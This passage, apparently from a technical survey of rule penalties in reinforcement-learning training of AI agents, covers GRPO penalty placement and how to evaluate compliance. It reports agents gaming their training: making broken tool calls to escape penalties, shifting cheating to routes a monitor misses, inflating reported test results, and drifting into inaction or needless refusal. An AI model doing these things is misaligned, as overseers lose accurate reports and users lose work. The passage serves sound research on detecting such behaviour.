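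Their method penalises the error and everything after it, whereas a return-to-go penalty applies to the violation and everything before it. In a mathematical solution, the steps after the first error often build on it and help to produce the wrong answer. When the violation is a forbidden command, only earlier steps, such as the plan to clear the directory, can have contributed to it. A trainer should therefore spare earlier steps only if they don't raise the chance of a violation or the trainer wants to keep them despite the risk.

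### Penalties that spread through shared parameters

Even a local penalty on exactly the right tokens affects other behaviour, because the same parameters produce every token. The final layer of a language model shows how. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$, and stores another vector $w_v$ for each candidate token $v$. The token's logit is their inner product, $w_v \cdot h$. When the trainer penalises token $v$ in a context with hidden vector $h^-$, the update subtracts a multiple of $h^-$ from $w_v$. In another context, with hidden vector $h^+$, the same token's logit then changes by

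$$-\eta A (1-p)\, \langle h^-, h^+ \rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ the size of the penalty and $p$ the token's probability in the penalised context. If both vectors have length 1 and their inner product is 0.9, a penalty on deleting someone else's directory has 90% of its effect on deleting the agent's own temporary files. The earlier layers change as well, which can increase or reduce the overlap.

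In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how penalties on wrong answers also affect right ones. They call it Lazy Likelihood Displacement when training lowers the likelihood of a correct response, or barely raises it, even though the response has a positive advantage.

To isolate the effect, they sampled 8 responses to each of a set of mathematics questions and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect responses. For each question, they reset the model to its original parameters, made a single GRPO update and measured how much the log-probability of the correct responses changed. They did this with three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Many correct responses barely became more likely, and with one model, a version of DeepSeek, a substantial share became less likely.

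Deng and colleagues then repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero. For many questions, the correct responses gained several times as much, so the penalties on wrong responses had been limiting their gains. With one model, however, some correct responses gained less without the penalties.

The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong responses were nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. The paper's theorem explains why. For each pair of tokens, one from a correct response and one from a wrong response, it multiplies the similarity of their hidden vectors by the similarity of the model's prediction errors at those tokens. The sum of these products, weighted by the size of the penalty, measures how much the wrong responses reduce the correct response's gain. A corresponding sum over pairs of correct responses measures how much they increase one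 another's gains. The more the first sum exceeds the second, the smaller the gain for the correct response.

The proof ignores clipping and assumes that earlier layers don't constrain how the hidden vectors move. Even so, the measure predicted actual changes reasonably well. For one model, the 10 questions it ranked worst out of 57 included 5 of the 10 with the smallest gains, compared with fewer than 2 expected by chance. For another model, the 10 it ranked worst out of 47 included 6 of the 10 with the smallest gains.

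The weights in the theorem are GRPO's advantages, so when a violation is rare, the tokens of the single rollout that contains it get a large weight. Most of those tokens will resemble tokens in the clean rollouts.

### Penalising fewer of the tokens

Deng and colleagues reduce the penalty on the tokens in a wrong response that do the most damage to the correct responses. To find these tokens, they compute a Negative Token Hidden Reward (NTHR) for each token in the wrong response by summing the products from the theorem over all tokens in all correct responses. If a token's NTHR exceeds a threshold, they multiply its penalty by a factor below 1. They base the threshold on how strongly the correct responses influence one another.

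One example in the paper is a question about how many odd primes are less than 30. The wrong response listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of its list of odd numbers, so it answered 8 instead of 9. NTHR gave high values to words such as "prime", "odd" and "intersection", which belong to correct steps. GRPO would have penalised those words as much as the faulty list.

In the single-update test, removing the penalty from high-NTHR tokens increased the gain of the correct responses on every question, while removing it from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only a little. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after full training runs.

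| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training set | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |

The average rose in all five cases, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, but the individual benchmarks are small. The largest gain, for the 3-billion-parameter model, comes entirely from AMC, a set of competition problems on which the model's score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%, or about five more correct answers. Its average on the other four benchmarks hardly changed.

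Deng and colleagues also tried removing all the penalties. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 39.84 when trained on positive advantages alone, 1.3 points below ordinary GRPO. The result comes from one model, and solving one more or one fewer competition problem would account for half of the difference. But it fits their view that penalties on wrong answers help overall and that only some tokens should be exempt.

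### How clean rollouts protect shared steps

Successful or compliant rollouts can cancel much of a misplaced penalty. If all 8 rollouts in a group start by reading the same file and one later breaks the rule, the total push on the shared step is

$$7 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{7}} - \sqrt{7} = 0.$$

The cancellation is exact only if the text before the step is identical and every token has equal weight. The original GRPO formula averages each rollout's loss over its length, so if a violating rollout is half as long as the others, each of its tokens counts twice as much as theirs, and half of the penalty on the shared step remains.

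Liu and colleagues call this cancellation a conflict, because a correct shared step should be reinforced but isn't. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) regard it as a benefit in *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR*. They argue that sampling several rollouts per prompt supplies a baseline and also prevents false penalties on the good parts of failed rollouts. With a rule penalty, a step that has no bearing on the violation should get no net reward or penalty.

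*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) measures the effect directly. During GRPO training, successful and failed rollouts contained similar shares of tokens that became more likely and tokens that became less likely, so a rollout's advantage poorly predicted whether its individual tokens became more or less likely. Compared with training on successful rollouts alone, GRPO made much weaker updates to formatting and template tokens, which rollouts tend to share.

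A local penalty can give up some of this protection. Return to the group of 8 successful rollouts, and suppose the violating one deletes a forbidden directory while four of the clean ones delete temporary files. The other three never face such a choice. With an inner product of 0.9 between the two contexts, and the same probability in each, the final-layer calculation gives these relative pushes on the deletion command:

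| Penalty | Forbidden deletion | Permitted deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response | −1.29 | −0.87 |
| Local | −2.65 | −2.38 |

The whole-response penalty gives each permitted deletion $+0.38$ because it occurred in a clean rollout. The local penalty gives it zero, and so does the task reward, since every rollout succeeded. The local penalty therefore discourages permitted deletions nearly three times as much and distinguishes less between the two kinds of deletion. This doesn't make the whole-response penalty better overall, since it also adds noise everywhere else. But it is a good reason to combine a local penalty with some credit for similar, permitted actions, and to include prompts where those actions are the right choice.

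### Training with one rollout per prompt

When a trainer samples only one rollout per prompt, no clean rollout of the same task can offset a misplaced penalty. To make up for this, Wu and colleagues filter tokens in failed rollouts, which they say makes single-rollout training stable. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter as a mask on high-probability tokens and reproduces the published results. On five mathematics benchmarks, single-rollout training with the filter averaged 35.3, compared with 36.3 for GRPO. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, it succeeded 90.5% of the time, compared with 78.6% for GRPO.

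Hu and colleagues' own method also uses one rollout per prompt, with the average score of the whole batch as the baseline. They acknowledge that this loses the cancellation within prompts, but it had no clear effect on scores in their main comparison. One run used 128 prompts with one rollout each, and the other used 32 prompts with four each. Over 30 paired evaluations on competition mathematics, the single-rollout run was ahead by 0.43 points on average. Late in training, the four-rollout run was ahead by 0.22. Both differences are smaller than the usual change from one checkpoint to the next, about 0.8 points.

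This result weakens the claim that single-rollout training needs a token filter. Good steps in a failed rollout also resemble steps in successful rollouts of other prompts, which may be enough to keep them from being suppressed. Groups of four provide little protection to begin with, so the result might differ with groups of 16.

The method depended on averaging over the tokens within each rollout. When Hu and colleagues averaged over all tokens in the batch instead, long failures had more influence than short successes. After about 150 updates, 45.3% of responses hit the length limit, compared with 17.2% in a run from the same checkpoint that kept the original averaging. In asyncwebrl, by contrast, averaging within each rollout led to longer rollouts, so the right choice seems to depend on the baseline and the task.

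Hu and colleagues also varied how many tokens of a failed rollout stayed in the update, keeping those where the model had been most uncertain. The model had 7 billion parameters and could use Python to solve mathematics problems. The table shows its best average accuracy during training and how often it called Python late in training.

| Share of failed rollouts' tokens kept | Best accuracy | Tool calls per rollout |
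|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.0 | 3.30 |
| 90% | 39.4 | 3.72 |
| 20% | 32.2 | 0.03 |
| 0% | 13.1 | 0.00 |

Sparing a tenth of the tokens from the penalty helped a little, but sparing all of them did far more harm than in Deng and colleagues' experiment, and the agent stopped using Python entirely. Using Python was harmless and useful, yet it disappeared in a run with no penalty, so a trainer who sees an agent stop using a tool can't assume that a penalty is responsible. The agent also stopped calling Python when trained with GRPO, but that run differed in too many ways to identify the cause.

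The benefit of light filtering may not last. In a separate mathematics run, keeping 90% of the tokens led by 37.91 to 36.89 after 2,000 steps, but the scores were level after 4,000.

### Penalising only the failures

Cancellation also disappears if the trainer applies GRPO's negative advantages but trains on the successful rollouts another way. *TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this to train on mathematics problems without an answer key. It samples 64 solutions to each problem and takes the most common answer as a provisional label. On solutions that agree with the label, the model is trained to match the predictions of a copy of itself that has seen the label. Solutions that disagree get GRPO's penalty.

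They cite Wu and colleagues for the resulting problem, that nothing offsets false penalties on good steps in the penalised solutions. Their remedy is to penalise only half of the tokens, chosen by the score

$$-\log p_t \times (1 - \hat{H}_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the token and $\hat{H}_t$ is the model's uncertainty at that point, scaled from 0 to 1. The score is highest for an unlikely token in a place where the model was otherwise confident. In one geometry solution, the mask kept the penalty on a false statement that a horizontal side was vertical and removed it from correct arithmetic.

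Removing the mask lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.5% to 45.4% on AIME 2026, from 31.6% to 29.5% on HMMT 2026 and from 54.7% to 50.0% on BRUMO 2025. This supports the concern about negative-only training, but the ablation compares the mask with no mask, so some of the gain could come from penalising fewer tokens. A random mask of the same size, like Deng and colleagues' control, would show whether the choice of tokens matters.

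The same imbalance can arise in rule training when a trainer replays stored violations without clean rollouts, or gives violating responses a fixed negative advantage and clean ones zero.

### From wrong answers to broken rules

Most of this evidence comes from models that gave wrong answers to mathematics problems, not from agents that broke rules. The same mechanisms should apply to rule violations, because GRPO's advantages cancel on shared steps whatever the score measures, and a negative advantage changes the same shared parameters whether it comes from a wrong answer or a forbidden command. The gains will probably differ in size, because they depend on how often rollouts fail and how closely the failures resemble the successes.

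The experiments also measured accuracy, which cannot show whether a filter has weakened a rule penalty. NTHR spares tokens that resemble those in correct responses. If clean rollouts contain permitted deletions, it could spare the forbidden one too, and the agent would still complete tasks as well as before. Filters based on probability have a similar weakness. If a forbidden command is 99% likely after a certain plan, Wu and colleagues' filter and Wang and colleagues' mask would probably spare it. Sparing the command itself makes little difference because its gradient is tiny, but the penalty then has to reach the plan.

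These filters were designed for failures whose cause nobody had located. When a locator has identified the offending span, the trainer can exempt that span and use the filter only to protect the rest of the rollout.

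## Checking that the model learned the rule

A successful penalty reduces the number of violations the locator flags. But that number also falls if the agent stops acting, rollouts drop out of the data, or the agent breaks the rule in a way the locator misses. Suppose a coding agent tries to fix 100 bugs, and a rule forbids it from deleting certain directories. The table gives invented results before training and four possible results afterwards.

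| Agent | Flagged violations | Actual violations | All deletions | Rollouts discarded | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| Learned the rule | 1 | 1 | 41 | 0 | 60 |
| Mostly stopped acting | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Ends hard tasks with an invalid call | 1 | 1 | 25 | 40 | 55 |
| Deletes by an unmonitored route | 1 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 60 |

Flagged violations fall by the same amount in all four cases. The agent that mostly stopped acting still breaks the rule in one out of five deletions, as it did before training. The agent that ends hard tasks early seems to have become better at fixing bugs, because it fixed 55 of the 60 bugs in the rollouts that the trainer kept.

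### Inaction

Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. In one set of runs they penalised each step that caused an error and gave no reward for finishing the proof and no credit for progress. The success rate fell to nearly zero in all three runs. They call this the inaction trap. The easiest way to avoid errors is not to attempt the proof. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per error and a tenth of the steps in a 20-step attempt cause errors, the expected penalty is $2\lambda$, compared with zero for making no attempt.

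A task reward of 1 makes the attempt worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds the expected penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent needs a success rate above 20%, which it may not reach early in training.

The airline customer-service agent started with an average reward of only about 0.1. When Li and Shi trained it with generic rules, such as confirming before a risky call, it stopped making those calls and its reward collapsed within a few iterations. At a success rate of 10%, 43% of groups of 8 rollouts contain no success, and only the penalty distinguishes the rollouts in those groups. Rules that were part of the job, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not cause a collapse. The agent needs the reservation's details to make a correct change, so obeying that rule also helps it finish the task.

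A model can still learn to do nothing when the penalty is local. Li and Shi's method penalises the offending tokens, which makes alternatives more likely, including doing nothing. The risk is probably greater for ordinary mistakes, such as a failed proof step, than for destructive commands that the agent can easily do without.

Li and Shi's TerminalBench result fits this explanation. The penalty cut violations per episode by more than four-fifths, and the agent remained active, taking about 13 productive actions per episode compared with about 4 under outcome-only training. Violations per productive action therefore fell from about 0.93 to 0.05, a larger improvement than the drop in violations per episode. Their full recipe also gives credit for compliant actions, which could account for some of the extra activity.

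Task success could not have answered this question here, because the agent rarely solved the tasks even without the penalty. With five runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference in success rate is about 4 percentage points, so the experiment might have missed the effect even if the penalty had halved the 12% success rate. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test the method on a model that succeeds more often.

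### Evasion

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a loophole in Cursor's training on real user sessions. Cursor at first discarded examples with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by "correctly including broken tool calls as negative examples".

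The model could learn this without ever being rewarded for a broken call. Discarding a rollout has the same effect on the update as giving it an advantage of zero, which is better than the negative advantage of a likely failure. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0 and the baseline is 0.5, the average over all tasks. If the model emits a broken call with probability $p$, the average push on the logit for doing so is

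$$p(1-p)\,(A_{\text{broken}} - A_{\text{attempt}}),$$

where $A_{\text{attempt}}$ is the average advantage of a genuine attempt. The table uses $p = 0.1$.

| Treatment of broken calls | Task with 20% success | Task with 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | +0.027 | −0.027 |
| Included with a score of 0 | −0.018 | −0.072 |

When the trainer discards broken calls, they become more common on hard tasks and less common on easy ones, which is the pattern Cursor reports. Cursor's post does not specify the baseline used in training. If it were the average reward of the kept rollouts for the same prompt, genuine attempts would have an average advantage of zero on every task, and the incentive behind this pattern would disappear.

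A trainer could create the same loophole by discarding rollouts that time out or that the locator can't read. Tracking the share of rollouts discarded for each reason would reveal the problem. An evaluation should count those rollouts as failures.

*Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents across several kinds of task, also reports problems with invalid calls. The language model that graded the rollouts was too lenient about invalid tool use, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward on one set of tasks. The researchers made the checks stricter, shortened the rollouts and ended any rollout with a malformed call immediately, with a reward of zero. Training then stayed stable for 100 steps, but several things had changed at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

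Cursor found a less obvious case in which the agent avoided penalties by postponing work. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. They noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward. A clarifying question might have seemed sensible in any one transcript, but the falling rate of edits revealed the problem.

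### Displacement

An agent can also switch from breaking the rule in the way the locator detects to breaking it in another way. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to produce this switch. An 8-billion-parameter model had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It returned a solution and a program to test it, and earned the reward if the solution passed that test.

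The model could cheat by returning a test that always passes, by removing the check that each number appears once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only tests that always pass. After training with a penalty on flagged rollouts, the model never used such tests, but it removed the number check in about 26% of rollouts, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. The size of the penalty, $\lambda$, made little difference because the penalty applied only to rollouts that the monitor flagged.

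Ward and colleagues then considered which model a developer would choose after seeing only the reward and the flagged cheating. Apart from their own method, the model that looked best on those two measures was one trained with the penalty, and it cheated in 28% of rollouts.

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and monitors that would lead to displacement, so their experiment doesn't show how common displacement is. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the number game, had a better result with a related model, as a flat penalty on detected cheating allowed the true success rate to recover and keep improving. The detectors may explain the difference, because that penalty depended on whether a rollout had cheated, while Ward and colleagues' monitor recognised only one kind of cheating.

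A detector's overall detection rate is a poor measure of the risk of displacement, where the model switches to violations the detector misses. Suppose breaking a rule adds 0.4 to the expected task reward and each detected violation incurs a penalty of $\lambda = 1$. A detector that misses half of all violations at random still imposes an average penalty of 0.5, so a violation lowers the expected score by 0.1. A detector that catches every forbidden shell command but no forbidden Python script may also detect half of all violations, but then the command lowers the score by 0.6 while the script raises it by 0.4, so training favours the script.

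To find displaced violations, the trainer needs a detector that was not used in training. If the penalty came from a list of forbidden commands, the evaluation could compare the protected directories before and after each step. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) separates its detectors this way. It selects training examples by counting the tool calls that a policy checker would deny. A separate flag records whether an attacker's hidden instruction succeeded, and the paper uses that flag only for evaluation, except in one baseline. If a trainer later adds the second detector to the penalty, the next evaluation will need a new one.

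### Comparing two placements

To compare a whole-response penalty with a local one, the trainer should start both runs from the same checkpoint and use the same detector, task reward, prompts and number of rollouts. The runs cannot share rollouts after the first update, because each policy then generates its own. But before training, the trainer can compute both gradients on the same large set of rollouts and measure how much noisier one is than the other.

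Errors in locating violations affect the run with local penalties more. This is a disadvantage in practice, but it is separate from the effect of penalty placement. Running the comparison first with a rule engine that locates violations exactly would show the effect of placement without these errors.

Each placement of the penalty needs its own $\lambda$. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) gives a minimum for a whole-response penalty, which must be larger than the gap between the highest reward available by breaking the rule and the highest available while obeying it. If these rewards are 1 and 0.6, $\lambda$ has to exceed 0.4 for the best strategy to obey the rule. The formula describes the best possible strategies, so training may need a different value.

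The learning rate also needs separate tuning for each placement. When Ward and colleagues tuned it for their own method and for the reward penalty, using only what a developer could observe, the best values differed by a factor of three. Each placement should get the same number of trial settings, and the tasks used to choose among them should not appear in the final test.

Suppose the best whole-response run has a violation rate of 2% and completes 60% of tasks, while the best local run has a rate of 4% and completes 66%. It isn't clear which is better. The trainer could raise $\lambda$ in the local run until its violation rate is also 2%, then compare task success again.

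Li and Shi's 2.4-times theorem-proving speed-up became a slowdown when the experiment was repeated. They explain that their software did not fix the random seed when sampling rollouts, and that training at this scale tended to end in one of two very different results. With five runs per configuration, they found a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Their method gave credit for progress instead of a penalty, but the same lesson applies to penalties.

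The results of their experiments with penalties varied just as much. Of three runs that combined the penalty for failed proof steps with a credit for progress, two collapsed and the third reached perfect success. Someone who trained only once could have concluded that the method was either useless or flawless.

The results should also include collapsed runs. When Li and Shi trained the 30-billion-parameter model on the outcome alone with a fast optimiser, three of the five runs failed. They average over only the stable runs but state how many failed. A reader who saw only the averages would overestimate how reliable the method was.

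According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, one seed can be enough to measure processing speed but not to establish a gain of two percentage points in accuracy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that the same models' scores on small mathematics tests also varied with the evaluation's random seed, with standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Repeating the evaluation reduces that noise, but measuring how much the training method itself varies requires repeated training runs.

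The test should include held-out tasks, new wordings of the rule and new ways to break it. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model on jobs with a limit on the total use of outside services, then tested it with a separate limit for each account. The model trained with a penalty broke the new limits to its advantage less often than the untrained model or one trained on the task reward alone.

Shen also tested the models on 32 new tasks in which the requirements for evidence and approval changed partway through. The penalty-trained model completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained only on the task reward. These runs show that a whole-response penalty can generalise, but they don't compare it with penalties on steps or tokens.

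### What to measure

**Violations per opportunity** is the number of violations divided by the number of times the agent could have broken the rule. If the rule is to read a file before writing to it, each write is an opportunity. This measure corrects for an agent that breaks the rule less often only because it does less. But the agent also influences which opportunities arise, and one that avoids difficult files may face easier ones. To compare penalties on responses, steps and tokens fairly, the trainer can save a few hundred situations just before an opportunity and sample each policy's next step in every one.

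The detector should check each step as well as the final state, or it will miss violations such as deleting a directory and later restoring it. Detecting rare violations also requires large tests. If an agent breaks the rule in none of 48 independent attempts, its true violation rate could still be about 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 opportunities without a violation.

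An independent check should measure whether the agent completed the task. In one of Shen's experiments, a model trained on reported test results raised its score almost to the maximum while making less progress on the actual repairs.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a test for web agents, reports Completion under Policy, the share of tasks completed with no violations. A trainer should also report task success and compliance separately, because an agent can fail this measure by breaking a rule or by leaving work undone. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, agents broke no prohibitions in 91.2% of 2,640 attempts at tasks that included them. Most failures on those tasks came from work left undone.

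**Permitted actions near the rule.** Collateral suppression may not affect overall success if the agent can finish most tasks another way. To detect it, the trainer needs tasks in which an action close to the forbidden one is allowed and useful. Shen created such tests by giving the agent the same job under a strict limit on outside services and under a higher one. The table shows results from 48 attempts under each limit. Lawful use means the agent exceeded the strict limit when the higher one allowed it, without breaking any rule.

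| Training | Violations under the strict limit | Lawful use of the higher limit | Work done under the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 68.8% | 0.834 |
| Task reward only | 75.0% | 100% | 0.999 |
| Task reward and penalty | 8.3% | 93.8% | 0.965 |

The penalty-trained model used the extra allowance more often than the untrained model, so it had not simply learned to avoid outside services. It differed from the model trained on the task reward alone by three attempts out of 48, which could easily be chance.

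A refusal is correct when the task has no permitted solution and a failure when it has one, so the trainer should count these cases separately. A safety score can hide the difference. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use a computer by imitating examples, without a reinforcement-learning penalty. Their safety benchmark measures how often an agent avoids completing something harmful, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that finds a safe way to continue from one that refuses or fails by accident.

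When Kang and colleagues replaced examples of working safely around a hazard with more examples of refusal, the avoidance rate barely changed, from 66.3% to 66.7%, but success on ordinary computer tasks fell from 49.7% to 43.2%.
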